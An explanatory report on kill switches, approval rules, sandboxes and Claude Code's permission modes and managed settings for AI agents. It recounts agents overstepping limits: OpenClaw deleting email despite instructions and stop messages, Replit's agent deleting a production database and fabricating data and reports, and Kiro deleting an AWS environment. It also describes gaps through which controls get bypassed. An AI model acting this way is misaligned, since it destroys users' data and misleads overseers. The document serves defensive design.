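# Kill switches and required-approval settings for AI agents: design, records and limits

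## What these switches are and where they act

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling software tools, not only by answering in text. Organisations that run agents use two kinds of switch to control them. One kind restricts individual actions, either by requiring a person's approval before the agent does certain things or by blocking changes to certain directories. The other stops the agent altogether. Vendors sell both under many names, and "kill switch" can mean anything from a dashboard button to a cancelled login, so it helps to know which part of the system a switch acts on.

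### The agent, the harness and the tool call

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, to do something such as read a file, change a file or run a command. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, stresses that the model never acts on the user's computer directly. The tool carries out the request.

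The harness sits between the model and the tools. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the software around the model that keeps the agent's loop going, routes its tool calls and returns the results. Because tool calls pass through the harness before they run, the harness can refuse them. Each of its permission rules allows a tool call, asks a person about it, or denies it. A permission mode, which applies to the whole session, decides what happens to calls that no rule has settled.

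Required approval is a setting that makes an agent wait for a person's agreement before it takes a named kind of action. With automatic denial, a rule refuses the call without involving a person, and the agent usually receives the refusal and carries on. Microsoft uses both in its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. The agent reads data freely, waits for a person before it changes anything, and cannot delete at all.

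A kill switch acts on the whole agent rather than on a single action. It halts a running agent, blocks its restart or removes its access. TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes three mechanisms. A hard stop ends the agent's processes and connections at once. A quarantine suspends one session so that staff can resume it later. A circuit breaker trips automatically when a measure such as spending passes a limit. TechTarget also insists that the switch should sit outside the harness, because an agent able to ignore a stop command will ignore it. It offers no evidence for that prediction, but the advice doesn't depend on it. If the only switch is inside the harness, a crash or misconfiguration there could disable it.

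### Five places to put a restriction

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The team keeps its code in Git, a version-control program that stores the project's history and settings in a directory called .git. Team members share their work by "pushing" it to a repository on a server. After fixing the bug, the agent also tries to push the code and edit a file inside .git, which nobody asked it to do. A restriction on either action can sit in any of five places, each further from the model than the one before.

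The control closest to the model is the prompt, the text that the model reads as it works. Many teams keep an instruction file with lines such as "Never push to main directly", and the harness passes the file to the model. Zheng and colleagues collected 2,116 statements from such files in 64 popular repositories and classed 64% of them as policies, meaning that they require, forbid or set a condition on something the agent does. The percentage is approximate because an AI system labelled the statements and people checked a sample of 100. An instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't block it, because models follow instructions only most of the time and because hostile text in a file or web page can redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

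Teams still use instructions partly because some rules are hard to implement any other way. About 17% of the policies in the study concerned style or reasoning, which leave no trace that other software could check. Nearly three quarters of the rest could be understood only with knowledge of the project or the current task. For example, a fixed rule for "Do not update dependencies without approval" can detect the update, but not whether somebody has already approved it.

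The next control outward is a permission rule in the harness. A deny rule on commands that begin with "git push" blocks the push before it starts, and an ask rule holds it until a person decides. The harness can also refuse an edit to .git if .git is a protected path, which is a file or directory treated more strictly than the rest of the agent's workspace. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces these rules and the model does not, so an instruction in the prompt cannot relax them. The agent keeps running and may try another approach.

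A harness rule is limited because it applies to the request and not to what follows from it. Anthropic warns that a rule on a command covers the form of the command Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that once a tool call has started another program, the harness can't monitor or control what that program does.

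A sandbox closes much of that gap by having the operating system limit which files and networks a process can reach. The push fails if the sandbox has no network access, and the edit fails if .git is read-only, whichever program inside the sandbox attempts it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists both restrictions as defaults for local use of Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the boundary holds even when a permitted command does more than its name suggests.

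But a sandbox restricts access by file and address, not by purpose, so one that lets the agent download code from the shared server may also let it upload code there. Zheng and colleagues add that a sandbox's error messages don't identify which policy the agent broke. A sandbox also may not cover the whole agent. The one in Claude Code covers shell commands and the programs they start, but the agent's built-in file tools run outside it under permission rules. So in the example, an edit to .git through a file tool still depends on the harness, whether or not the sandbox is on.

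The agent's credentials are the fourth place where a switch can act. The shared server accepts a push only from a caller with permission to make one, and an agent usually proves it has permission with an access token, a usually short-lived credential for using a service. Without the token, the server rejects the push even if the harness and the sandbox both allow it. Microsoft keeps real credentials out of the agent's environment. A tool such as Git receives a placeholder that can be used only once, within one tool call, for one operation at one destination. A proxy outside the sandbox exchanges the placeholder for a real, short-lived credential as the request goes out. Microsoft adopted this design after an agent in an early test obtained a credential that the harness had not issued.

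Taking away credentials doesn't prevent the edit to .git, because editing a local file requires no token. The agent also keeps running with whatever it already has on the machine. The kill switch from Okta, which sells identity software, acts on credentials. An administrator manually disables the agent's record and related entries, which stops the agent from obtaining new tokens. How long existing tokens remain valid is determined separately.

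The network and the model service are the switch points furthest from the agent. A gateway outside the agent's machine can drop the connection to the shared server, so the push fails whatever token the agent holds, but the edit still goes through. The model service, often operated by another company, runs the model and returns its output. When it rejects an agent's requests, the harness receives no further tool calls, and the agent stops acting on both the repository and the .git directory. A program that the agent started earlier can still run to its end, and an edit already on disk stays there.

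Controls farther from the model are harder for the agent to interfere with, but they do not necessarily cover more. Credential controls and network blocks cannot prevent the edit to .git, for example. Only the harness, the sandbox or a complete stop can. Microsoft argues for moving controls outward because an agent may end up bypassing anything it can inspect or change, but it reports that it still had to close a gap in which an action blocked through one tool remained possible through another channel.

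### Why some directories get stricter treatment

An agent that fixes bugs must be free to edit source code, and a person can review its changes before anybody uses them. Changes to some other files take effect later and automatically, without waiting for a review, and often with more authority than the agent had when it made them.

The .git directory is one such place. It holds the project's history and can also hold hooks, small scripts that Git runs at set moments. Anthropic notes that running Git in an unfamiliar directory can execute that directory's hooks. Shell start-up files are another such place, because they run whenever someone opens a terminal. In both cases, an edit the agent makes within its limits can later run outside them, under the developer's own account. Changing the history itself does a different kind of harm, since the team relies on it to see and undo changes.

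The agent's own settings are a more direct problem because they contain the permission rules, so an agent that can edit them can change what it is allowed to do. They may also name helper programs for the harness to start, and NVIDIA points out that these often run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's published list of protected paths for Claude Code covers all these groups, as well as the configuration of code editors and package managers.

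Recording a change in Git (a "commit") writes to the .git directory, so a sandbox that makes the whole directory read-only also interferes with commits. When several working copies share one .git directory, a common arrangement, Anthropic's sandbox allows the writes that a commit needs but blocks changes to hooks and configuration.

Approaches also differ on whether a person's approval should be enough. Claude Code can ask the user to approve a write to a protected path. NVIDIA would remove that option for the agent's configuration files and have people edit them by hand, because users who see many prompts get into the habit of accepting them. NVIDIA's approach is better for the agent's own rules, since one careless approval there can weaken every later check.

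### Tightening and loosening

Turning on required approval, protecting another directory and stopping an agent all tighten control, meaning the agent can do less afterwards. Deleting an approval rule, adding a website to the permitted list and restarting a stopped agent all loosen it. Turning a feature off can do either. Turning off a sandbox loosens control. Claude Code has an automatic reviewer, a second AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic tightens control when it turns this reviewer off from its servers, because new sessions then start in a mode that asks the user instead.

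Wrongly loosening a control is worse than wrongly tightening it. If a control is too tight, it interrupts work and somebody soon complains, but if it is too loose, nobody may notice until whatever it was guarding has been harmed. Several designs therefore make controls easier to tighten than to loosen. When a developer opens a project that brings its own settings, Claude Code applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, but applies its allow rules only after the developer has said that the folder is trustworthy. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the owner of the data sets the maximum access that any agent may receive. The paper proves, under stated conditions, that rules for a particular agent can only narrow that access. ActPlane lets agents write rules for themselves, provided these never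 weaken the ones already in force.

However, tighter controls can make agents perform worse. *Permission Denied*, a 2026 paper, tested coding agents on a standard set of command-line tasks under three levels of security policy. It found that every combination of model and harness did worse under the stricter policies, completing fewer tasks, costing more to run, or both. In the tests by Millstone and colleagues, on simulated versions of two workplace systems, agents fulfilled 79.1% of stand-alone requests without the controls and 60.9% with them.

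Those losses fall on the people waiting for the agent's work, which gives them a motive to relax the rules. This is the main reason to separate the power to tighten the rules from the power to relax them. Anyone who sees trouble can be allowed to stop an agent or add a restriction, while an administrator or the owner of the data decides on restarts and exceptions. Organisations usually enforce this through a managed policy, a group of settings that an administrator deploys and ordinary users cannot loosen. OpenAI (2026) runs Codex among its own staff with "requirements" of this type. Stopping an agent can also do harm, since a halt in the middle of a transaction can leave work half-finished, and an organisation may want to limit who can stop the agents its business depends on.

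### When the control itself fails

A control is software, so it can crash, lose its connection or encounter a file it cannot read. It fails open if work continues without it, and fails closed if work stops. Failing open avoids interrupting people over a minor fault, while failing closed interrupts them but keeps the protection in place.

The same product can allow actions when one safeguard fails and block them when another does. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation as of June 2026, if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless somebody has changed a setting to make this a hard failure. But if the server that automatically reviews an action returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. OpenAI's Codex also holds back an action when its automatic review fails or times out. Required approval can fail too, because nobody may be there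 to answer. When Claude Code runs from a script with no user present and no permission mode set, it denies calls that need approval unless the operator has arranged another way to approve them.

A kill switch fails open when the order to stop never arrives and the agent keeps running. TechTarget recommends having the agent lock itself or switch to a limited mode whenever it loses contact with the system that could stop it. This only works if something other than the model carries it out. Microsoft describes an agent that was instructed to complete a series of safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. A service the checks relied on became unavailable partway through, and the agent shut the machine down anyway. Nothing blocked the shutdown because the safeguard existed only as an instruction.

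### Five questions for any switch

The protection that a switch gives in practice depends on the answers to five questions.

1. **What does it stop?** It may stop one tool call, a class of actions, a session or every copy of an agent. Whatever it leaves running belongs in the answer.
2. **Who may change it?** The answer can differ for tightening and loosening, and it has to rule the agent itself in or out.
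3. **What is recorded?** An audit log is a record of who did what and when, kept for later inspection. A log of blocked actions is of limited use if it omits the moment when somebody relaxed the rule.
4. **How does it combine with the agent's other permissions?** One layer may forbid what another allows, and a second tool may reach the same result by a route that the switch does not cover.
5. **What happens when it fails?** It fails open or closed, and either somebody learns of the failure at the time or the organisation finds out from the damage.

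## Three incidents in which an approval rule did not hold

In two of the three incidents below, the rule was only an instruction to the model. In the third, the harness required permission by default, but the agent had an engineer's unusually broad access. The first-hand accounts and the press reports differ in places on the damage and the cause.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave it access to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". On 23 February 2026 she reported on X that it had started deleting emails anyway.

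Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog, with a description of her screenshot. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

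Accounts of the damage vary. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. The posts that Willison quotes give no number.

Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold the whole session, including the user's instructions and the emails the agent has read. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction* documentation, recent messages stay intact and the full conversation remains on disk, but the model no longer sees the older part. If the summary omits an instruction,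 the model no longer has it. Yue said the agent had worked well for weeks on a "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she said her original instruction was lost in the process.

VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, describes a window of 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), of which roughly the latest 20,000 survive compaction unchanged. An instruction typed at the start of a long session may therefore be lost. Standing instructions in certain files last longer because the harness reloads them from disk. OpenClaw can also remind the agent to save important notes before compaction, but the guide warns that this step is skipped if the window overflows first. The guide is based on public documentation and personal experience, not a log of Yue's session, so it can't confirm that her instruction disappeared this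 way.

Yue was not sure of the full cause. She had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. The agent's later apology, in which it admitted breaking her instruction, is weak evidence of what was in the model's context window at the time, because she had already told it that it was deleting emails without her approval. The saved transcript and summary would be much better evidence.

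The way OpenClaw recognised stop commands is a likelier explanation than compaction for the failure of the stop messages, which were among the most recent in the conversation. PC Gamer quoted an X user who said that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run, and noted that Yue had sent only variations of it. According to its release notes, version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt a run (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes do not mention Yue, but they suggest that the earlier version had treated two of her messages as ordinary conversation. Even after the change, the phrase had to be the whole message. A person in a hurry may well write something longer, so a stop button would be safer than a list of phrases.

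The rule about waiting for approval was in the prompt, the weakest of the five places for a restriction. The agent had access to the mailbox and could run commands on the Mac mini, so it could delete email without approval from anything outside the model. A March 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec Approvals* describes a stronger option, a setting that requires the user's approval before each command runs. The harness can send approval requests to a chat app, so Yue could have refused them from her phone. If a request can't reach anyone, the command is blocked by default.

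A looser version of the same setting, which requires approval only for programs missing from a permitted list, might not have helped. The list identifies each program by its location on disk, so a user who permits the mail program to let the agent search the inbox also lets it delete mail. Requiring approval for every command avoids that problem but also interrupts the user for every search. An access token that can read mail but not change it would be a better choice for a task that needs only suggestions. A deny rule on deletion commands would also have held, regardless of what remained in the model's context. Yue's settings are not public, though the screenshot shows commands running one after another while she objected.

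After the incident, the agent added a rule to its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. The harness reloads that file, so the rule should survive compaction, but it is still only an instruction.

According to its documentation, OpenClaw keeps a copy of the user's active request in the summary, even after repeated compactions. But when a summary takes too long to produce, OpenClaw can drop older messages without summarising them, with an entry in its logs but no notice in the chat. According to the documentation, the session would otherwise become unusable. An approval rule that exists only in those messages can therefore be lost while the agent keeps working, which is failing open in the terms of the fifth question.

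### The Replit database deletion, July 2025

Replit sells an online service in which an agent builds and runs software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent several days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted the entire database "during a code freeze and shutdown".

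The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reported Lemkin's claim that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to SFist (2025), the agent also acknowledged an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. Before the deletion, Lemkin had complained in a post that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" (quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*). A code freeze is a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software.

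Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing but the agent enforced it. Even a properly enforced code freeze might not have protected the database, because teams usually enforce one by locking the code repository, and a database has its own permissions. Lemkin needed a restriction on the data itself. The agent evidently had permission to delete live records, and the reports describe no separate check on that permission.

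Many of the reports repeated the agent's own explanation to Lemkin, which was that it had "panicked" and that the deletion was a catastrophic failure of judgment. This doesn't establish why the deletion happened, because a model asked to account for an earlier action generates a plausible explanation the same way it generates any other text. This agent had also already proved unreliable about the incident. Lemkin said it had fabricated reports and user data and had told him that recovery was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that reverses database changes, and according to an article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit was able to recover the data. The lasting damage was therefore smaller than the first posts implied, although Lemkin didn't know that when he relied on the agent's answer.

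Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, said that the rollback also reverts the conversation with the agent. A user who restores the database could therefore lose part of the evidence of what the agent was told and what it replied. It would be safer to copy the conversation first, or to keep an audit log that a rollback can't alter.

Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that Replit's chief executive apologised for the incident. Geeks Around Globe lists separate development and production databases and safer rollback among the company's fixes. People build and test software in development, while production holds the live data that customers use. With the two separated, an agent working in development can delete only the development copy, even if it misreads, forgets or disregards an instruction.

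Separating the development and production databases would have stopped the deletion, provided the agent had no credential for the production database. This works by limiting the agent's authority, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising a dangerous command. But changes made in development eventually have to reach production, and some of them alter the structure of the live database. That step needs its own approval, preferably from someone who can see exactly what will change, because an agent that can carry it out alone could still damage the live database.

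### The AWS interruption and Kiro, December 2025

The third incident happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and involved its own coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times made it public in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes in mid-December. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

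The system was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services. In its published reply, Amazon said that the disruption affected only this service in one of its 39 geographic regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The Decoder, citing Amazon's statement to Reuters, reported that the region was one of the two in mainland China. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say in the reply how long it lasted. The figure of 13 hours comes from the newspaper's sources.

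Amazon denied that AI was the cause. It attributed the event to user error, specifically a "misconfigured role", a role being a set of permissions that a person or program uses when working with AWS. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. It said a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool, or with no tool at all.

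The two accounts largely agree about the agent's permissions. Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. If so, an engineer's excessive access automatically passed to the agent. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted the environment by hand. But its reply does not address the report that Kiro chose to delete it. The role's broad access made the deletion possible but does not by itself explain that choice.

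In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reported that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, used the phrase "accountability laundering" to describe companies blaming an algorithm when something goes wrong. Her remarks followed a discussion of Yue's inbox. Amazon blamed a person's access rather than an algorithm. That explanation may be accurate, but it leaves out the organisation's decision to let an agent inherit all of its operator's permissions.

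The case involved two approval rules. One was Kiro's request for authorisation, which is part of the harness. Amazon described the default but did not say whether Kiro asked in December, or what the engineer agreed to if it did. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which could mean that the request was switched off or that somebody gave a broad approval at the start. The other was an organisational rule that changes of this kind normally needed a second person's approval, but according to the newspaper the engineers involved did not require it.

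Employees also described an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant Amazon had used before Kiro. Amazon told the newspaper that this event did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and in its published reply it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements do not rule out a purely internal disruption. The December incident is better documented because Amazon confirmed the service, the month and the faulty role.

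A narrower role would have been the most dependable protection. Without permission to delete the environment, Kiro could not have deleted it, whatever the agent decided or the engineer approved. Administrator policies can control when Kiro asks for approval, but they don't narrow a role that is too broad. Amazon itself named the overly broad role as the cause.

Amazon added staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". The peer review requirement is consistent with the employees' account that a second approval had not been compulsory in practice. How much it helps depends on what the reviewer sees. A colleague who reviews a specific plan to delete and recreate an environment may well object. If the colleague only approves an engineer's access and the agent chooses its method later, the review comes too early to catch the deletion.

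## Claude Code: approval rules, protected directories and managed settings

Amazon did not say whether Kiro asked for authorisation in December. In Claude Code, whether the agent has to ask depends on the permission rules, the session's permission mode and the settings files that contain both. Anthropic's documentation explains how these fit together, but it describes what the software should do, which is weaker evidence than an independent test. Some details also depend on the installed version.

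### Deny, then ask, then allow

Claude Code checks each tool call against deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule requires the user's approval, and an allow rule lets the call run without a prompt. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode.

A specific rule gets no priority over a broad one. In an example from Anthropic, one rule denies every command of Amazon's cloud command-line tool, and another allows a single command that only lists stored files. The deny rule blocks that command too. An allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a ban for one safe use. Whoever writes the rules has to write narrower deny rules, or drop the ban and rely on the approval prompt for commands that no rule allows. Similarly, a command that matches a broad ask rule still needs approval even if a narrower rule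 allows it.

Deny rules for files can contain exceptions. For example, a list can block every file whose name ends in .env, where developers often keep passwords, except sample.env. But an exception only affects rules from the same source, so a project's settings can't exempt a file that an administrator has denied.

Several of the finer matching rules also favour restriction. If the model chains several commands, the chain can run without a prompt only if every part is permitted, but a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches it. If a path leads through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location), an allow rule applies only if both the link and its target match, while a deny rule applies if either does.

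Teams can add their own checks with hooks, which in Claude Code are scripts that run before a tool call. A hook can block a call that the rules would allow, but if it approves a call, the deny and ask rules still apply.

Mods are add-ons that run their own code in Claude Code. If the machine has no managed settings and the session has no Team or Enterprise login, a mod the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. With either managed settings or such a login, the deny rule holds by default, though the organisation can change that. An individual developer therefore has to trust a mod as much as the rules.

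When Claude Code asks for approval, the effect of a refusal depends on whether the user adds a comment. If they do, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and carries on working. Refusing without a comment in the main conversation ends the agent's turn, so a user who wants the agent to stop rather than try something else can leave the comment out.

### The permission modes

Claude Code has six permission modes. In Manual mode, the agent can read files in its working directory but needs approval for most edits, commands and network requests. In acceptEdits mode, it can also edit files and run common file commands in that directory without approval, which suits developers who prefer to review changes afterwards. In Plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes changes, but normally can't make edits until the user accepts the plan.

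In auto mode, an automatic reviewer takes over most approvals. The dontAsk mode refuses every call that would otherwise need a prompt, so a script never waits for an answer. The last mode, bypassPermissions, drops nearly all prompts and checks. Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine where the agent can't damage the host system.

From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, unless a setting or an unsupported model prevents it. Earlier versions did this only on some plans. So on a default installation, most actions that once needed a person's approval now go to a second model. An organisation that wants a person to approve a particular action has to write an ask rule for it or choose another mode.

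When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every shell command, and restores them when the session leaves. Narrow rules, such as one that permits the project's test command, stay in force. The reviewer also takes account of instructions like "don't push" in the conversation, but compaction can remove them, as Yue believed had happened to hers. Anthropic advises using a deny rule when the restriction has to hold.

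### Writes to protected paths

Anthropic's current list of protected paths also includes the local copy of an organisation's policy, any settings file the user named when starting the session, and the folders from which Claude Code loads mods under development. A few parts of the .claude settings folder, including the agent's plans and memory notes, are exempt because the agent has to update them as it works.

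An allow rule in a settings file cannot approve writes to protected paths in advance, because Claude Code checks for a protected path before it checks the allow rules. The permission mode determines what happens to the write. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Manual and acceptEdits prompt the user, auto sends the write to the reviewer, dontAsk denies it, and bypassPermissions allows it.

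Plan mode handles writes to protected paths less predictably. If auto mode is available during planning, the reviewer decides whether to allow the write. Otherwise, the user decides. But in an interactive terminal session that the user started with bypassPermissions available, the model still has an instruction not to edit anything, but Claude Code doesn't enforce the planning restrictions, so the write goes through without a prompt.

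When Claude Code asks for approval to write to the .claude folder, the prompt can include an option to allow further edits there for the rest of the session. This is convenient when someone has asked the agent to reorganise its own configuration, but one careless approval can also open the agent's rules to further changes. NVIDIA advises people to edit such files by hand because of this risk.

Two stricter options come closer to that advice. In a session started with the "restricted" option, the automatic reviewer can't approve a write to a protected path, and Claude Code can't enter bypassPermissions. A setting that confines the file tools to the working directories also stops them from changing settings files, whatever the mode. The second option protects an agent's own rules better because it removes the prompt that a tired user might accept.

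### Two actions compared

Suppose a developer has one rule that allows "git push" and another that requires approval for it. The agent tries to push its work, then uses a file tool to change something inside .git. No ask or deny rule covers that change. The table shows what happens when the developer is at the terminal.

| Permission mode | Push covered by an allow rule and an ask rule | Write inside .git |
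|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks the developer | Asks the developer |
| acceptEdits | Asks the developer | Asks the developer |
| auto | Asks the developer | Automatic reviewer decides |
| dontAsk | Refuses | Refuses |
| bypassPermissions | Asks the developer | Runs without asking |

The push never runs unattended, because the ask rule takes priority over the allow rule in every mode. Even in auto mode, Claude Code asks the developer rather than the reviewer. In bypassPermissions mode, ask and deny rules still apply, but allow rules have no effect. If a script runs Claude Code in that mode with nobody present, Claude Code refuses the calls it would otherwise ask about.

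The .git result under bypassPermissions occurs because the mode switches off the product's built-in protection but leaves explicit rules in place. It looks odd because a changed hook in .git can do more harm than an ordinary push. To keep the agent's file tools out of .git, a team using this mode needs its own deny rule for edits there. Ordinary commits should still work, because the rule doesn't cover files that Git writes itself.

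A few other actions can still lead to a prompt under bypassPermissions. According to Anthropic, they include:

- tools that need an answer from the user
- connections to outside services that the organisation has set to require approval
- certain messages between sessions
- deletion of a critical directory, such as the user's home directory or the root of the file system
- since version 2.1.257, some reads outside the working directories, if a setting blocks such reads

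Since version 2.1.281, the deletion prompt has had a two-minute countdown in the terminal. If it runs out, Claude Code refuses the command and the agent carries on, so an unattended session doesn't get stuck. Version 2.1.311 weakened the prompt by letting users turn it off altogether under bypassPermissions with a variable set before launch. Anthropic warns that this is only for environments whose contents are expendable. The variable has no effect if any deny or ask rule covers shell commands, file edits or file reads, so an organisation can keep the prompt by deploying one such rule.

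### What the user and the project can change

A developer can add or remove permission rules while the agent is working, and the change applies from its next tool call. Developers create many rules less deliberately, by answering a command prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then usually saves an allow rule that applies to every later session in the same repository, whereas an approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends. Anthropic says Claude Code offers the lasting option only when the prompt can display everything the new rule would permit, so in principle the developer makes an informed choice. The rules still accumulate, so the list is worth reviewing from time to time.

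The developer can also change the mode with a keystroke, and switching to auto needs no confirmation. Some command prompts include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode in one step. Claude Code leaves this option out when an ask rule or a hook forced the prompt, because auto mode would still show the same prompt. Switching to bypassPermissions is harder, since the developer has to make it available when starting the session and accept a warning the first time. The model can't change the mode, even if the developer asks it to in the chat.

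A project's settings file comes with the code, so a stranger may have written it. Claude Code therefore applies the project's allow rules only after the developer trusts the folder. The file can also set the starting mode for terminal sessions, overriding the developer's own default. It can set the mode to acceptEdits, for example, but not to auto or bypassPermissions, so a downloaded project can't switch off the prompts by itself.

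Claude Code never shows the trust question when it runs from a script. It ignores the project's allow rules in these runs but may still use other content from the repository. If somebody else wrote the code, Anthropic advises deciding beforehand what the run may execute.

### What the administrator can lock

Managed settings, Anthropic's name for a managed policy, take precedence over user and project settings files and command-line options. For most settings, a lower level can't override the administrator's value, though in a few security-related cases a stricter value from the user still applies. A deny rule applies at whatever level it is set, so a developer can add to the administrator's restrictions but can't cancel them.

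The `disableBypassPermissionsMode` and `disableAutoMode` settings remove the most permissive modes, bypassPermissions and auto. Both work in any settings file, so developers can set them too, but only an administrator can make them binding on others. If `disableAutoMode` reaches a session already in auto mode, the session leaves that mode. Before version 2.1.251, the session stayed in auto mode until it ended.

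An administrator can also set a default starting mode for everyone, but Anthropic notes that people whose sessions start in Manual can still switch to auto. An organisation that wants to rule out auto mode has to disable it.

The third lock, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, works only in managed settings. It makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from every other source. Without it, a developer can add an allow rule to remove the prompt for any action that the administrator has neither denied nor made subject to approval.

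However, the lock also discards the deny and ask rules that developers and projects have written. For example, a project's rule that keeps the agent away from customer data would stop working once the lock is on. Anthropic tells administrators to move any deny and ask rules they rely on into the managed settings. They should collect these rules from the projects before turning on the lock, or it will remove restrictions they don't know about.

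The lock can also stop legitimate work. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, runs on Claude Code and normally supplies its own allow rules for the folders a user connects. Claude Code drops those rules when the lock is on. In a session set to require approval before edits, Cowork can't show the approval prompt, so writes to those folders fail until an administrator adds rules for them.

If a person must approve every push, the main requirement is a managed ask rule, because it produces a prompt or a refusal in every mode. If a person must approve writes to protected paths, the administrator needs to disable both `bypassPermissions` and `auto`, which leaves only modes that prompt for approval or refuse the write.

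### Where managed settings come from

An organisation can deliver managed settings in four ways. It can send them from a server, either Anthropic's or a gateway the organisation runs, or set them through the operating system's policy mechanism, usually with device-management software. An administrator can also place files in a system directory on each machine. On Windows, the settings can also be stored in a registry value that belongs to the individual user. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* states when Claude Code reads each source.

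| Rank | Source | When Claude Code reads it | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server-managed settings | At startup, then hourly | Owners of the organisation's Claude account, or whoever runs the gateway |
| 2 | Operating-system policy (macOS profile or machine-wide Windows registry value) | At startup, then every 30 minutes | Administrators of the machine |
| 3 | Managed settings files | At startup, then whenever a file changes | Administrators of the machine |
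| 4 | Per-user Windows registry value | At startup, then every 30 minutes | The user |

Only the first three count as administrator sources, and Claude Code ignores the per-user registry value if any of them is present. The third row has an exception under the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on a Windows machine, because an ordinary user there can write to the directory that holds the managed files. A developer with administrator rights on their own machine can also edit the second and third sources. Device-management software can restore the policy on a schedule, but it is simpler not to give developers those rights.

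With server-managed settings, users can't edit the original, but Claude Code keeps a copy on their machine. A change to that copy lasts until the next successful download. Anthropic describes these settings as a "client-side control, not a security boundary" and says that on a device the organisation doesn't manage, a user can bypass them without administrator rights. For devices the organisation does manage, it recommends deploying settings through the operating system. Server-managed settings are therefore better suited to preventing careless mistakes than to stopping users who deliberately try to bypass them.

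By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one real setting and ignores most of what is in the others, even for settings that the chosen source leaves out. Anthropic calls this "first-wins". Suppose the security team distributes a deny list through device management, and a colleague later uses the web console to set a default model. The console ranks higher, so Claude Code stops applying the deny list. The developer gets no warning, although the status command lists the sources that Claude Code skipped.

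Claude Code reads some settings from every administrator source, exempting them from the first-wins rule. These include locks on the sandbox's network access and bans on particular external tools. Anthropic's list of exemptions does not include permission rules or the lock on bypassPermissions.

From version 2.1.242, an administrator can choose to merge the sources instead. Claude Code then combines lists such as deny and allow rules, applies the strictest value of each lock, and for most other settings uses the value from the highest-ranked source. The administrator has to turn merging on in the highest-ranked source, so settings in a lower-ranked source can't opt that source into the policy. Claude Code never includes the per-user registry value in the merge.

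A drawback of merging is that it also adds allow rules from the lower sources to the policy. Anthropic recommends it only if administrators control every source below the top one. If they do, merging is safer, because an unrelated setting in one source can't remove the restrictions in another. Otherwise, the organisation should put its whole policy in a single source and check the output of the status command on a sample of machines.

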